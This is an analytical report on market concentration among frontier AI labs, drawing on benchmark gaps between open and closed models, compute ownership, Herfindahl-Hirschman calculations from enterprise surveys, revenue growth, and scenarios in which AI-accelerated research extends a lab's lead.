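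These scores stop in June, and both leaders now have newer models. In November, Epoch was testing Anthropic's Fable 5.2 against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Amodei said that month that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that none had a large lead.

### How far behind the open models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a good one limits how much the leading labs can charge and gives smaller developers something to build on. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January.

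According to Epoch AI, when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to a rough doubling of the length of task a model could complete half the time. If that still holds, the 8-point gap means the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open models can.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch warns that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to well-known tests, which would hide part of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. However, the private tests may have made open models look worse than they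 are if the testers used outside providers that ran the models badly.

Open models lag the leading closed models by a few months, but for many customers a model that is several months old may be good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Yet the difference in revenue is much larger. Many of the best open models come from China, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the country's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

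### Computing power and capital

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*). Chinese companies own just over 5%, and their share has fallen over time (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

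The labs that use the chips are less dominant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American labs had in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | Best estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
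| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI's estimated ranges for OpenAI's and DeepMind's computing power overlap so much that DeepMind may have had more. Developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch works partly from their electricity use and spending, and its estimates involve some guesswork, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world total at only 10% to 15%, and the combined share of all five labs at probably under half.

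Anthropic reached the top of the index without owning many chips, so a newcomer doesn't have to build its own data centres first. But Anthropic rents computing power mainly from Google and Amazon, which sell competing models, and now from SpaceX too. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a journalist's warning that much of the company's computing power relies on competitors. Such a lab could pull far ahead only if its rivals kept supplying it with computing power.

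Staying near the frontier has become much more expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It now spends $1 billion about every nine days, as much as it budgeted for an entire model in its 2023 investor deck, though part of the current spending goes toward serving customers.

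Anthropic has signed leases and purchase commitments worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is about 11 times the record sum it raised by selling shares to the public. Funding rounds don't include such commitments, so the top labs' share of venture funding leaves out most of their financial advantage. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that limits Anthropic. A new lab without Anthropic's sales would find it much harder to get suppliers to agree to contracts that large.

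### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, two firms with equal shares score 5,000 and four score 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when a big firm takes customers from a small one, even if the number of firms stays the same. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

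For the five labs in the table above, the index is about 2,220. Five equal labs would score 2,000, so computing power is spread fairly evenly among them.

The longest data series on customers comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which surveys companies about the language models they use. Menlo Ventures (2025) gives OpenAI's share at the end of 2023 and every provider's share in mid-2025. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's starting share from an earlier Menlo report, and Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* gives the figures for late 2025.

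| Share of business use | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| Google | – | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | – | 9% | 8% |
| Index | At least 2,644 | 2,131–2,300 | 2,834–2,850 |
| Equivalent number of equal firms | At most 3.8 | 4.3–4.7 | 3.5 |

Concentration fell as OpenAI lost its early lead, then rose again as Anthropic built its own. The lower figure in each range assumes that many tiny firms divide the rest of the market, and the higher figure assumes that a single firm has all of it. The mid-2025 index also counts DeepSeek's 1%.

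The recent rise is less certain than the fall. Menlo surveyed 150 people in the summer of 2025, and the later figures come from a survey of 500. If each person had named one main supplier, chance alone would change Anthropic's share by eight points or more about 8% of the time. Aigazine describes the late-2025 figures as shares of use but discusses them alongside spending, so the two surveys may not have measured quite the same thing. Menlo has also invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025), so it benefits when Anthropic looks like the leader.

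a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, based on a rival investor's survey, instead puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of what large companies spend on models. The venture capital firm attaches a disclosure note to its findings. It surveyed only 100 chief information officers, all from very large companies, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. They expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, and Anthropic's and Google's to be 18% each.

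OpenAI's 56% share puts the index at 3,136 or more, and the expected shares for 2026 put it at 3,457 or more. The two surveys put different firms in the lead, but both show a market about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms.

The index can also be used to estimate roughly how Anthropic's founding affected concentration. Based on Menlo's late-2025 survey, the index is about 2,840. Without Anthropic, it would be about 4,990 if all of Anthropic's customers used OpenAI instead, or about 3,630 if they were split among the other named firms in proportion to size. Other labs might have grown up in Anthropic's place, which would narrow the difference.

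### Revenue and the cost of switching

Company accounts are more reliable than surveys. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. In the first three quarters of 2026, it took in about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion. Quarterly growth therefore slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

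Epoch AI calculated that after each company's revenue reached $1 billion a year, Anthropic's grew tenfold annually and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. When a challenger grows faster than the leader, concentration falls until the two are level, then rises if the challenger keeps growing faster. Menlo's figures follow the same pattern.

Customers may be getting harder to win away. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than half of those spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30% in late 2025. A company that has built its work around both would find leaving more expensive.

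On the other hand, a16z found that 78% of the companies it surveyed used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. A customer that already has two suppliers can easily move more of its work to the better one.

The market for products built on AI models looks more open. Menlo Ventures counted at least 10 AI products with yearly revenue above $1 billion, and 50 above $100 million.

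### The forecast that nobody would catch up

Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch. The index contradicts this prediction if it meant that the leaders' positions would be safe. In August 2025, Anthropic was behind OpenAI, xAI, Google and Alibaba, but within ten months it was level with the leader. xAI fell from second place to more than 12 points behind the leader. Other developers also caught up with GPT-5, the leading model of 2025. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5.

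The forecast looks better if it means that outsiders would struggle to join the leaders. Every company that has led the index since GPT-5 had billions of dollars and years of experience by then. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, was still nearly 7 points behind in June 2026 after spending enormous sums to hire rivals' researchers. The leaders can therefore overtake one another often while joining them becomes too expensive for nearly everyone else. The forecast also concerned the years after 2026, so it is too early to judge it.

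### Whether AI research tools could make a lead last

If a lab's AI speeds up the lab's own research, a short lead could grow. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Doubling every month for a year would multiply their use by 4,096, so this growth can't last long.

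Both figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster research goes. If writing code takes 40% of a project and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise that to 1.7, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. In its November filing, Anthropic also treated its threshold for a doubling of overall progress as reached. That is a much stronger claim than the figure for code, but outsiders can't check it.

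Even a real doubling might not help the leader. In a hypothetical example, one lab starts three months of ordinary work ahead of another, and a year passes.

| What happens to research speed | Lead after a year, in months of ordinary work | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs double their speed | 3 | 1.5 months |
| The follower doubles its speed four months after the leader | 7 | 3.5 months |
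| The leader doubles, the follower speeds up by half | 9 | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles | 15 | 15 months |

Four months of exclusive use of a better model barely extends a leader's lead in time, because the follower works faster too once that period ends. Amodei's estimate that Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos for about that long is hard to reconcile with the idea that private use of a better model was rapidly extending that lead. To make a short lead last, the leader would have to keep better tools than its rivals permanently, or have many more chips to run them on.

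In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the index, as one would expect if both had similar tools. Their growing lead over the other labs could reflect a research advantage that only those two have, or just the ordinary timing of releases. Ten months of scores aren't enough to tell which.

### Concentration without a prophecy

Even a clear rise in concentration would not show that belief in a single winner had caused it, because high fixed costs could have the same effect. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier models, and serving them costs half of that. If each lab has to spend $10 billion a year on research and training to keep up, the remaining $100 billion can support ten equal labs. If that cost rises to $50 billion per lab, it can support only two, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 1,000 to 5,000. This would happen even if nobody expected a single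 winner.

The belief that one lab will win could still contribute to concentration by raising the cost of competing. Investors who expect one lab to take the whole market may pay for more computing power than ordinary profits would justify, and competitors would then have to match that spending or drop out. But if these investors funded several labs, they would keep more of them in business than the market could support, and the field would look less concentrated until the money ran out.

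Ordinary demand explains at least some of the spending. Axios reported that computing power fell short of demand despite record investment, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found demand for AI output growing much faster than supply. In April 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Axios, OpenAI's heavy spending on computing was reducing demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. If investors had expected the biggest spender to win everything, that spending should have made OpenAI's shares more attractive.
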